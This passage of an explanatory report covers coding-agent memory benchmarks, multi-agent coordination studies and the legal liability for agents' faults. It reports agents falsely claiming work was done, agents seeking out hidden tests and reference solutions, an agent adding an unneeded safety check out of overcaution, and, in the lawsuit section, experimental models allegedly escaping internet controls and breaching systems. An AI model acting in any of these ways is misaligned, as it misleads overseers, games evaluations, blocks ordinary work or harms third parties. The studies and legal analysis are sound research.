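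| System | Average gain, six domains | Points gained on the 19 bug reports |
|---|---|---|
| Plain context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 2.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 0.7 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 3.0 |
| Plain context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 0.7 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 0.9 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 1.6 |
| Plain context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −1.6 |

The best system, which used plain context, achieved only about a quarter of its possible improvement. ACE cost about twice as much to run and gained a third as much. With GPT-5.4, however, plain context only tied with Mem0. On the bug reports, Mem0 and ACE both gained more than plain context did with the same model, but the results varied so much between runs that these differences may be noise. Four of the twelve systems did worse on the bug reports with their history than without it.

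Asawa and colleagues give an example of experience misleading an agent, which was forecasting furniture sales year by year. After one round, the agent decided it had overestimated sales of king-size beds in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated them and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. It responded to each error, but let the latest result override everything it had seen before. A software team makes a similar mistake if it reacts to one double charge by banning retries everywhere.

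Work on human baselines for some of the tasks is still under way, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, so nobody can yet say whether 25.4 per cent is worse than an engineer's gain. The leaderboard lists the same twelve systems as the paper, and none of them uses a model released since the spring of 2026. Asawa and colleagues also left out systems that update their own weights. The software score mainly rewards familiarity with the code. An agent could become much faster at finding the right file and still repeat a particular mistake.

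### Which experience helps

Records of past attempts help agents most when they are short and concern the right problem. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,100 software tasks and another 376 linked to them, usually because one GitHub discussion referred to the other. They ran Claude Code on the first group and saved a full record and a short summary of each attempt, including unsuccessful ones. They then gave an agent 99 of the linked tasks under five conditions.

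| What the agent received | Tasks solved out of 99 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No past experience | 26 | 26.26% |
| All the full records, to choose from | 26 | 26.26% |
| The full record of the linked task | 27 | 27.27% |
| All the summaries, to choose from | 22 | 22.22% |
| The summary of the linked task | 34 | 34.34% |

When given the right summary, the agent solved eight more tasks than it did with no experience. The summary was about 217 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while full records averaged more than 25,000, which presumably made the useful part easy to miss. When the agent had to choose summaries itself, it found the one for the linked task only 36 per cent of the time and solved four fewer tasks than with no help.

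A difference of four tasks could be chance. The benefit of the right summary is better supported, because it also appeared with all five models that Zhu and colleagues tested on the full set of 376 tasks, where it ranged from one to five percentage points. A team would rarely get the whole benefit in practice, because the researchers already knew which summary to supply. Three retrieval tools that had to find the relevant experience themselves solved between 24.24 and 30.30 per cent of the 99 tasks.

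The payments team should expect the same difficulty. A note about the double charge would probably help an agent writing automatic retries for refunds, but the refund ticket may not mention charges, so a search for similar wording could miss the note. An engineer who remembered the incident would be more likely to see the connection.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Commit* that an agent tends to reinforce its own errors if it reflects on its attempts without a reliable answer to compare them with. They let an agent learn from changes that experts had already made to a project. For each change, the agent first attempted the task without seeing the answer. It then compared its attempt with the version the experts had accepted and recorded what it had missed in a document of reusable lessons.

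After learning from 24 past changes, the agent attempted seven later ones. In the best of four set-ups, the overlap between the files it edited and those the experts edited rose from 61 to 80 per cent. Its changes were 69 per cent longer than the experts', compared with 159 per cent for the same model without this training. In one task, the untrained agent edited an unrelated file, while the trained one went straight to the right place.

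The lessons did not help with everything. In the set-up for which Li and colleagues give details, the models that judged the results rated the untrained agent's coding style better slightly more often. In another set-up the lessons barely helped, and on one task the agent kept a safety check that the code didn't need, apparently because the lessons had made it overcautious. The study used only seven test tasks from one project, so it shows mainly that the method is worth trying. Most teams already have the material to try it, because every pull request that a reviewer corrected contains an attempt and a better answer.

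### One lesson for every copy

Human engineers are far from perfect learners. They forget, they skim the postmortem, and many leave within a few years, taking what they know with them. When the engineer who handled the double charge resigns, her replacement may never hear about it unless someone re-enacts the incident or he happens to read the file.

A lesson for an agent can spread much more quickly, because the team can add a sentence to a shared instruction file that every later session will load, whichever engineer is using the agent. The experiment with the two login modules suggests that one such note can eliminate a repeated mistake. The note may even work with another provider's model. In the two tasks Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tried with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model followed rules he had written mainly while using Claude.

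A team can also test whether an agent has learned something by replaying its work. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Nobody can rerun an engineer's week without her memory of an incident to see whether that memory made a difference. A company may therefore be able to teach a lesson to all its agents more reliably than to its staff, provided people can state the lesson in a sentence or turn it into a test.

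The same reach makes a bad lesson more harmful. Colleagues can argue with an engineer who wrongly concludes that retries are always dangerous, but if an agent writes that conclusion into a shared file, every later session starts with it. Woolford and Suzuki found agents treating a false line in a summary as their own earlier finding, and a memory file could spread such a line to the whole company. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi guards against this by letting agents add log entries freely but requiring his approval for any change to a rule.

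Someone also has to notice that there is a lesson. In the experiments where agents improved most clearly, a person had made the team decision, picked out the relevant summary, or written the correct fix. A payments team that keeps writing down what went wrong can expect its agents to stop repeating many of those errors. For errors that nobody has described, the team still depends on someone who remembers the double charge and recognises the same danger in a ticket about refunds.

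## Can agents work as members of a team?

An engineer who remembers the double charge can prevent a similar error in the refund code only if she warns its author in time. Engineers on the payments team also rely on each other to give warning before changing a shared function, to deliver the work they promised, and to admit early when they are stuck.

### What colleagues owe one another

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, described these duties two decades before coding agents, with examples from cockpits and an army exercise. They set out four requirements for people who work together:

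1. They agree, usually without saying so, to pursue shared goals even at some cost to their own short-term ones, and to tell the others if they drop out. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact.
2. They are predictable enough for the others to plan around them.
3. They are directable, so they change course when the others need them to.
4. They maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share, and repair it when it turns out to be wrong.

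Team members have to work constantly to maintain common ground. In the army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. A software team's list of recent changes has the same weakness, because it doesn't show who has read it.

Klein and colleagues also wanted automation to signal trouble while there was still time to act. An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without the crew noticing. When it nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. Designers usually add an alarm with a fixed threshold, which tends to go off too early or too late. A coding agent creates a similar problem if it spends two hours working around a failing test before reporting that it is stuck.

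In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They imagined that future agents might participate like a young child or a novice, taking instructions too literally and missing what matters to the others. Language models have since removed one obstacle by letting agents write to each other and to people in ordinary English, so it seemed reasonable to expect teamwork to follow.

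### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) was the first large measurement of whether AI agents can work as a team. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents try to add different features to the same open-source library. They work at the same time on separate copies of the code and can message each other. The researchers then merge the two copies and run tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent also tries to add both features alone.

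When the benchmark appeared in January 2026, pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The headline figure, however, is a drop of 30 per cent, which a workshop version of *CooperBench* describes as an average "across all task difficulties". Pairing agents reduced success most on tasks of medium difficulty. On very easy tasks the agents had effort to spare for coordination, and on very hard ones a single agent often failed too, so including both extremes presumably lowers the average drop.

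The 30 per cent figure therefore understates the loss on typical tasks. Across all five models in the January version, single agents succeeded 1,039 times and pairs 558 times, a fall of 46 per cent. The figure in the conference version is "at least 30%". One of the paper's senior researchers said in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) that the best agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work.

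Dividing a job always adds some difficulty, so it is fairer to compare agents with people who divide the same job. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents under the same constraints solved three out of ten. Lack of coding skill doesn't explain the difference either. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of agents using the best models failed about half the time.

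The researchers closely read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32 per cent, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported it done, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner had relied on the report because it could not see the other agent's copy of the code. In the remaining 26 per cent, the agents failed to communicate. In one case, an agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?", got no answer, and both agents continued on their own assumptions.

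Even an explicit warning did not always help. In an exchange that Stanford HAI quotes, the first agent warned the second that adding the first's code to the second's copy would cause a conflict. The second replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. The code was a pattern for recognising identifiers, and the second agent's version left out the curly braces that the original allowed. The merged program kept this faulty version and failed its tests.

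Agents used up to a fifth of their steps to message each other. This reduced the number of merge conflicts, which happen when two agents edit the same lines and the software can't combine the edits automatically. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs where the first message included a plan, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others. However, messaging did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents agreed on which lines each would edit, but often not on what the code should do.

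One pair of agents had to add two options to a function that groups items in a list. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and file names. They never confirmed with each other whether grouping should ignore capitalization by default, and the result failed.

On 46 of the tasks, the success rate fell as teams grew, from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. The experiment was small, but it suggests that adding agents cannot make up for poor coordination.

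### When two requests collide

The agents in these pairs had at least been told that they had a partner. In a large company, two developers may ask agents to change the same code without knowing about each other. Suppose one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants an option to sort it in descending order. An agent that received both requests could write a single sorting command that does both. If two agents each received one request, each might rewrite the command correctly for that request, but the two versions would conflict.

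*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce ParallACT, a newer benchmark of 155 pairs of requests. In 85 pairs, the requests are contradictory, like the two sorting requests. Both need changes to the same code, and one program can satisfy both only if somebody designs it to. In the other 70, the requests are complementary, meaning the two pieces of code have to fit together. In the payments system, for example, one agent might mark a failed payment as "declined" while another writes code to email customers whose payments are marked "failed". Each piece of code would work as its agent intended, but customers would not get the email.

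The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. The table gives the share of pairs where the final program met both requests. Cost is the price-weighted number of tokens, relative to one agent doing both jobs.

| How the agents worked | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
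| One planner that delegates to two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, with a shared message file | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, with inboxes and set checkpoints | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
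| Two at once, each given the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

When two agents were unaware of each other, success fell from 62 to 16 per cent on contradictory pairs and from 86 to 57 per cent on complementary ones. The pattern held across three open-weight models, each in two different harnesses, with average success falling from 60 to 19 per cent on contradictory pairs and from 72 to 53 per cent on complementary ones.

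Most of the single agent's failures were ordinary coding errors, such as putting logic in the wrong function. In 58 per cent of the two-agent failures on contradictory requests, each agent's code passed its own tests and only the combined code failed. In those cases, both agents could have written truthful work reports. Giving the agents their tests in advance raised the single agent's success rate to 98 per cent, but two separate agents still reached only 38 per cent.

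These figures do not show how often requests need coordination in practice, because Mediratta and colleagues chose pairs that do. When two individually correct changes to the same code failed together, the merge software reported a conflict 98 per cent of the time, so an engineer would have known to intervene. The complementary failures are more worrying, since 53 per cent of them merged without warning and then failed because the two halves used different names or data formats. A team would need to test the combined program to catch these before customers did.

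### What messages recovered

Telling each agent that another agent existed made no significant difference. The best communication setup gave each agent an inbox and told it to announce every intended change and agree on it with its partner before continuing. On contradictory pairs, this raised success from 16 to 32 per cent but nearly doubled the cost, and the success rate was still only about half that of a single agent. On complementary pairs, it recovered 20 of the 29 percentage points lost, using about a fifth more tokens than two agents unaware of each other.

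The agents mostly discussed the right things. In 88 per cent of conversations about contradictory requests, they talked about the code that both had to change, and in 59 per cent they reached a concrete agreement. This is better than the vague and inaccurate messages that Khatua and colleagues found with older models, although the tasks also differ. But the agents caused trouble by checking for messages mainly when they started and finished. Recipients never read about a third of messages, and they read only 21 to 23 per cent of messages before their first edit.

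A harness could deliver messages automatically, but that is probably not enough. The harness in the January experiments did this, and letting the agents talk still didn't raise the success rate. In ParallACT, some pairs agreed on a correct joint design but still failed, either because each agent left the merging to the other or because they wrote the agreed code in slightly different styles, which caused a conflict.

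Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, which makes sense when a user might be lying. But when two agents work on separate copies of the code, neither can verify what the other says. The researchers suggest that agents back their promises with something the partner can use, such as the exact first line of a new function, which gives its name and inputs. They repeatedly tried to improve the instructions but gained little, and they now recommend training agents to cooperate.

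Knowing the other agent's request helped much more than having a channel for communicating. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent its partner's full request, the success rate on contradictory pairs rose to 56 per cent, though at 2.74 times the single agent's cost. In 85 per cent of those conversations, the agents chose an owner for the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent without one. Sometimes having an owner meant that one agent implemented both requests and the other withdrew, which is sensible for a pair but a wasteful way to run a team.

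The cheapest remedy was to have the agents take turns. The second agent started only after the first had finished, so it could see the new code and build on it, and the pair succeeded almost as often as the single agent, at a similar cost. But taking turns gives up the speed that parallel work is meant to provide, and with a hundred agents, the last would have to wait for the other 99.

When agents took turns on contradictory pairs, the second agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added in 23 per cent of handovers. The researchers expected that showing agents the edit history, including who had made each edit, would prevent this, but overwriting rose from 15 to 30 per cent of handovers in their comparison. The agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. A human engineer who saw a stranger's recent change would more likely wonder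 what it was for, and could ask.

### Plans, owners and titles

Many of these problems disappear when one party sees all the requests and divides up the work. The planner in ParallACT did no coding itself but gave each request to a separate subagent. It scored only four points below the single agent on contradictory pairs. With the open-weight models, planning raised average success on contradictory pairs from 19 to 46 per cent, but on complementary pairs only from 53 to 59 per cent, so a plan evidently does not guarantee that the pieces will fit together.

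Much larger teams of agents have succeeded when they shared a goal. Mediratta and colleagues point to agents that search for mathematical proofs, including OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier-Stokes problem, and to large groups of coding agents that take their tasks from a central planner. These successes are compatible with the failures of independent pairs because, in a planned project, somebody has already chosen subtasks that fit together. Mediratta and colleagues doubt that a central planner could do this for a company where thousands of developers make separate requests, since the planner would become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Central planning would probably work for a payments team with a dozen engineers.

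How a plan divides the work also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents build ten web applications from university coursework, including a chat service and an online shop. They organised the teams in ten different ways but kept the instructions and the model the same. A grading program tried out each application and scored it out of 100, and the agents had up to three rounds to improve it.

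With the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, the chat service scored 89.9 when agents worked in a fixed sequence from design to testing. It scored 43.0 under a process modelled on open-source projects, where agents worked independently and reconciled their changes in review. The open-source process averaged 73.5 across all ten projects and three models. One of the two best arrangements, in which the team turned the requirements into tests before anyone wrote the program, averaged 83.3. Agreeing early on what counted as finished seems to have prevented a lot of later argument. Most combinations ran only once, so small differences between arrangements mean little.

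Clear ownership helped when a function involved several parts of the program. In an application for tracking company equipment, for example, approving an equipment loan had to update the database, check the user's permissions and appear correctly on the screen. Teams scored 82.4 when one agent owned the whole of such a function, but 57.2 when they divided the work by technical layer. Under the layered division, no agent was in charge of the whole function, so when it failed, it wasn't obvious which agent should receive the failure report.

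Ren and colleagues conclude that heavy management makes teams worse, but their results are less clear. Teams under a project manager had the highest average scores on two of the ten applications, the chat service and a marketplace for data labelling, and mostly ranked in the middle on the other eight.

Calling an agent the coordinator does very little on its own. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) reports on 1,902 runs in which up to sixteen agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on small programming tasks. In some runs, one agent's instructions named it the coordinator, but the others did not start sending their messages through it, and the team did not reliably succeed more often. Unlike the ParallACT planner, this coordinator had not seen the whole job or divided it up, and it had no better view of the work than the other agents.

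In one task, eight agents each wrote one step of an invoice calculation. All ten runs failed because the agents never agreed on whether to round the amounts at every step or only at the end, though they discussed it in every run. No agent was responsible for the decision, because it concerned the boundary between their steps. If customers had received these invoices, a manager looking for the agent at fault would have found that all eight had done what their instructions required. Bovens's problem of many hands can also arise when AI agents do the work.

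Larger teams of agents can also send more messages. Destefanis and Aste found that when an eight-agent team worked on a task with only four parts, the four agents with nothing to do sent 62 per cent of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Requiring the team to use shared files cut output tokens by about 42 per cent on this kind of task, since several agents could read the same note. The requirement added overhead on a task where the agents were already coordinating through files.

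### Agents among people

Most coding agents still work with people rather than in teams made up only of agents. A person can make up for some of an agent's weaknesses by reading its messages promptly or noticing that two requests conflict. There is less evidence about these mixed teams than about all-agent teams, and much of it concerns models that only review code.

In *Engagement in Code Review*, twenty engineers received comments on their own code from two or three peers and from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. They considered their relationships and the team's customs before responding to peers, and harsh comments took effort to absorb. The model's criticism was easier to take because it was consistently polite, but it was also long-winded and often missed the context of the code, so the engineers worked harder to find what was useful. When the researchers changed the prompt to produce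 clear, concise and practical comments, the engineers reported less effort and seemed more willing to adopt the suggestions.

An agent that makes no social demands on its colleagues may thus be comfortable to work with. But Klein and colleagues thought an agent should also adapt to what people need to know at a given moment, because every unnecessary message takes up the team's time. A reviewer who has to read three pages to find one real fault loses time, whatever the tone of the writing.

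The compact also requires an agent to accept the team's goals. Destefanis and Aste graded their agents with hidden tests. The agents searched for these tests without being told to, and some read them and the reference solution. In a further 244 runs, decoys replaced the real files, and agents still tried to access the hidden material about four fifths of the time. Some of this may be innocent, since engineers often read tests to learn what a program should do. But a manager who asked for a working program would want to know if the agents had worked from the tests or the solution. The finding about coordinators also held in the decoy runs, so access to the answers does not explain it.

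Most of the evidence about when agents ask people for help, or object to a bad request, is indirect. Tang and colleagues found that agents rarely corrected themselves without prompting, but they studied developers' complaints, which would miss cases where an agent raised a concern before the developer noticed a problem. In the January experiments, an agent's question went unanswered, but it had asked another agent, and a human engineer would probably have replied.

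The payments team could measure this by giving an agent twenty tickets that fail to mention a danger, such as double charging, and twenty that are complete, then counting how often it asks a question before writing any code. The team wants an agent that asks about the incomplete tickets and starts work on the others. An agent that never asks would build the dangerous version. If it asks about all forty, the engineers would soon learn to approve everything without reading.

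## Who answers under contracts and the law

When an agent's retry code charges customers twice, contracts divide the cost between the software team's company and the agent's provider. The law determines what either of them owes the customers, who usually have no contract with the provider.

### The providers' terms

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Replit and the services of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two researchers independently read the documents as they stood in February 2026 and sorted their clauses by topic. The terms were much the same throughout. The provider gives the user whatever rights it has in the output (the code or text the model generates), and the user becomes responsible for making sure the output is correct and lawful.

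Under OpenAI's terms, users "own the Output" but "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". Anthropic's consumer terms also assign the output to the user and put all the risk on the user. The payments company would therefore own its retry code and, as far as the provider is concerned, bear the cost of any faults in it.

Many of the documents also contain liability caps or indemnities. A liability cap limits what the provider can owe its customer. Anthropic's consumer terms set the limit at the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, often including the cost of lawsuits by outsiders. Replit's users promise to cover any loss their use of the platform causes Replit. JetBrains's users must defend the company against claims about their inputs and outputs, so a user could have to pay JetBrains's legal costs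 in a dispute over code that JetBrains's own product generated. Cursor's indemnity is narrower and covers unauthorised use, breaches of law or of other people's rights, and content the user submitted.

Contracts sometimes protect the customer too. OpenAI promises to indemnify enterprise customers against claims about output, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. The indemnity also excludes beta services. Such indemnities generally cover copyright and other intellectual property claims, so they would help a company accused of copying code more than one whose code overcharged its customers.

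Treude compared published terms, several of them for consumers, but large companies often negotiate their own. His study shows the terms a customer starts with and does not measure who has paid after real failures.

Treude objects mainly that providers wrote these terms for assistants that suggest code while a human watches. The terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intentions, "effectively collapsing 'delegation' into 'use'". A developer who accepts one suggested line has the same duties as one who lets an agent rewrite forty files overnight. Anthropic's terms do mention "Actions", including manipulating software, but the user bears the risk of those too. Treude would like responsibility to follow the stages of the work, with separate entries for starting a task, approving a plan, carrying it out, and merging or deploying the result.

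A provider could reply that the customer chose the task, the permissions and the amount of review, and that the provider never saw the ticket. This is a reasonable defence if the ticket did not mention the risk of double charging. The defence is weaker if the model has a fault that no ordinary review would catch, because only the provider could have found and corrected it.

Farrag and Saber found a sharper conflict in Cursor's documents. The terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but the product documentation describes a feature that evaluates a pull request itself and records an approval if the estimated risk is below a threshold set by the team. A team that turns this feature on is still responsible under the terms for the evaluation it has delegated to Cursor's product.

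### Product liability in the European Union

A liability cap in a contract does not normally bind a stranger whom the software harms. In the European Union, that person may have a claim under the new Product Liability Directive. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for national governments to write it into their own law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so no court has yet decided a case under them. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

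The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether installed or used through the cloud, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes source code itself and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. An older program can come under the new rules if an update modifies it substantially, for example by adding a hazard that the original risk assessment did not foresee.

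To establish liability under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Listing every possible danger in the instructions does not make a defective product safe.

A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable if that behaviour causes harm, even if the manufacturer could not have predicted the particular harm. This addresses much of what worried Matthias about his adaptive elevator. However, the manufacturer has a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time would not have revealed the defect. Countries may remove this defence for particular types of product. Where they keep it, a person injured because of a flaw in a model could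 go uncompensated if nobody knew how to detect the flaw.

The Directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds all the technical information. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which in the payments example could include the agent's transcripts. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the evidence is still too complex for the claimant after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

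However, the Directive compensates only people, not businesses, and only for certain kinds of damage. Much of the harm that a coding agent is likely to cause falls outside it:

| What the faulty software did | Does the Directive cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Charged a customer twice | No | The customer lost only money |
| Destroyed someone's family photos, with no backup | Yes | It covers the destruction of data that people do not use professionally |
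| Destroyed a company's accounts | No | It excludes businesses and professional data |
| Exposed customers' addresses | No | It leaves privacy breaches to other laws |
| Made a medical device injure a patient | Yes | It covers personal injury |

The customers who paid twice would therefore have to rely on their contract with the shop or on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Rules on negligence still differ from country to country.

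Where the Directive applies, two companies can be liable for the same damage, such as the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component in it. The injured person can claim the full amount from either. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes that person, so a $100 cap would not reduce the claim. Whichever company pays can try to recover money from the other under national law. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions, so an AI provider might argue that a badly written ticket caused the defect.

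It is unclear whether the provider of a coding agent would count as the manufacturer of a component or only as the supplier of a tool, and courts will have to decide. Like a machine in a factory, the agent helps to make the product but does not ship with it. The code it generates does end up in the product, but under the provider's own terms that code usually belongs to the customer.

### Oversight duties in the AI Act

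The EU's AI Act sets rules for how companies build and use AI systems. As Farrag and Saber summarise it, Article 14 requires the designers of a high-risk system to make sure that people can effectively oversee it, and Article 26(2) requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Both duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Farrag and Saber found nothing in the Act's classification that puts coding agents in that group. On this reading, neither article requires anyone at the payments company to read the agent's pull request. If an agent helped write a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, the two articles would require human oversight of the screening system in use, not of the agent.

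### Blaming the software

At least one company has tried to avoid liability for what its software told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. This contradicted the airline's page on bereavement travel, which the reply linked to. Moffatt flew, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

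Moffatt then brought a small claim in British Columbia. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which he described as "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The phrase "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument, though later accounts often attribute it to Air Canada.

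Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He did not treat the airline as automatically liable for the chatbot's error, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. The decision also has limited weight as a precedent because, as Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court. The airline had also prepared its case badly and did not supply the contract terms it relied on.

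The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone sued for developing, modifying or using an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The law firm Baker Botts says the ban took effect on 1 January 2026, describes it as narrow, and presents it as a corollary of the supposed IBM slide.

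The ban was largely a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) cites Moffatt's case as an attempt to use the defence but reports no known case in which a defendant won with it. Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even relevant evidence. The final text lets defendants present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much others were to blame.

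If a customer sued over the double charge, the payments company could not defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to skip a check. It could still argue that no careful team would have foreseen the omission, or that the provider was partly at fault. Courts may struggle to separate the barred defence from the foreseeability argument, since a company may call an agent's behaviour unforeseeable because the agent chose it.

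The statute also creates no new duty to pay. In a negligence case, the plaintiff still has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care. If everyone was careful and the agent still caused harm, the plaintiff can lose even when no one blames the AI.

### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit pending in a California court may show how far a developer is liable for its own agents. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

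According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems and Hugging Face's. The dispute is about what OpenAI knew, how it behaved and what it told the public.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and deliberately left out the safeguards it puts into its public models. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80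 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

The complaint makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a party believes something to be true but does not know it first-hand. No court has ruled on them. OpenAI objected in a statement that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

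The state is suing under two laws, one prohibiting unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other covering public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines would.

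A victory for the state would not settle who pays when a customer's coding agent causes harm. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there was no customer to share the blame. Bonta also does not seek damages for Hugging Face or for the owners of the five customer datasets that the agents accessed.

Other suits have similar limits. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same business-practices law, asking for court orders (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a suit that includes claims of negligence and strict liability (liability without fault). Those claims bear more directly on what a developer owes for a product that other people use,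 but the product in that suit is a chatbot for the public.

### A leak of customer data

Suppose the payments team asks an agent to find out why some retries fail. The agent adds code that logs every failed payment, including the customer's name, address and purchases. It saves the log in a folder anyone on the internet can open. An engineer approves the change, and three weeks later a stranger publishes the log. The shop spends $500,000 on legal advice and on notifying and compensating customers.

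The customers would claim against the shop first. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to compensation, including for distress, if an organisation harms them by breaching the regulation. The shop decided what data to collect and why, so the main duties fall on it. To escape liability, it would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the leak, which would be very difficult because it released the code. The European Parliament and Council deliberately left such leaks out of the Product Liability Directive. If the same change had also destroyed customers' private files, customers who could not recover them for free might have a separate claim under that Directive.

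If a customer in California sued the shop for negligence, the shop could not defend itself by saying that the agent had exposed the log autonomously. It could argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the argument would be weak, because the team could have found the fault by trying to open the folder from an outside computer.

Customers could also sue the provider. The cap in the shop's contract would not normally bind them, since they never agreed to it. They would have to prove that the provider was careless and that this caused the leak. The provider would answer that the shop chose the task, gave the agent access to the data and released the code. California's statute expressly allows evidence about other parties' share of the fault. Most customers would find it easier to sue the shop.

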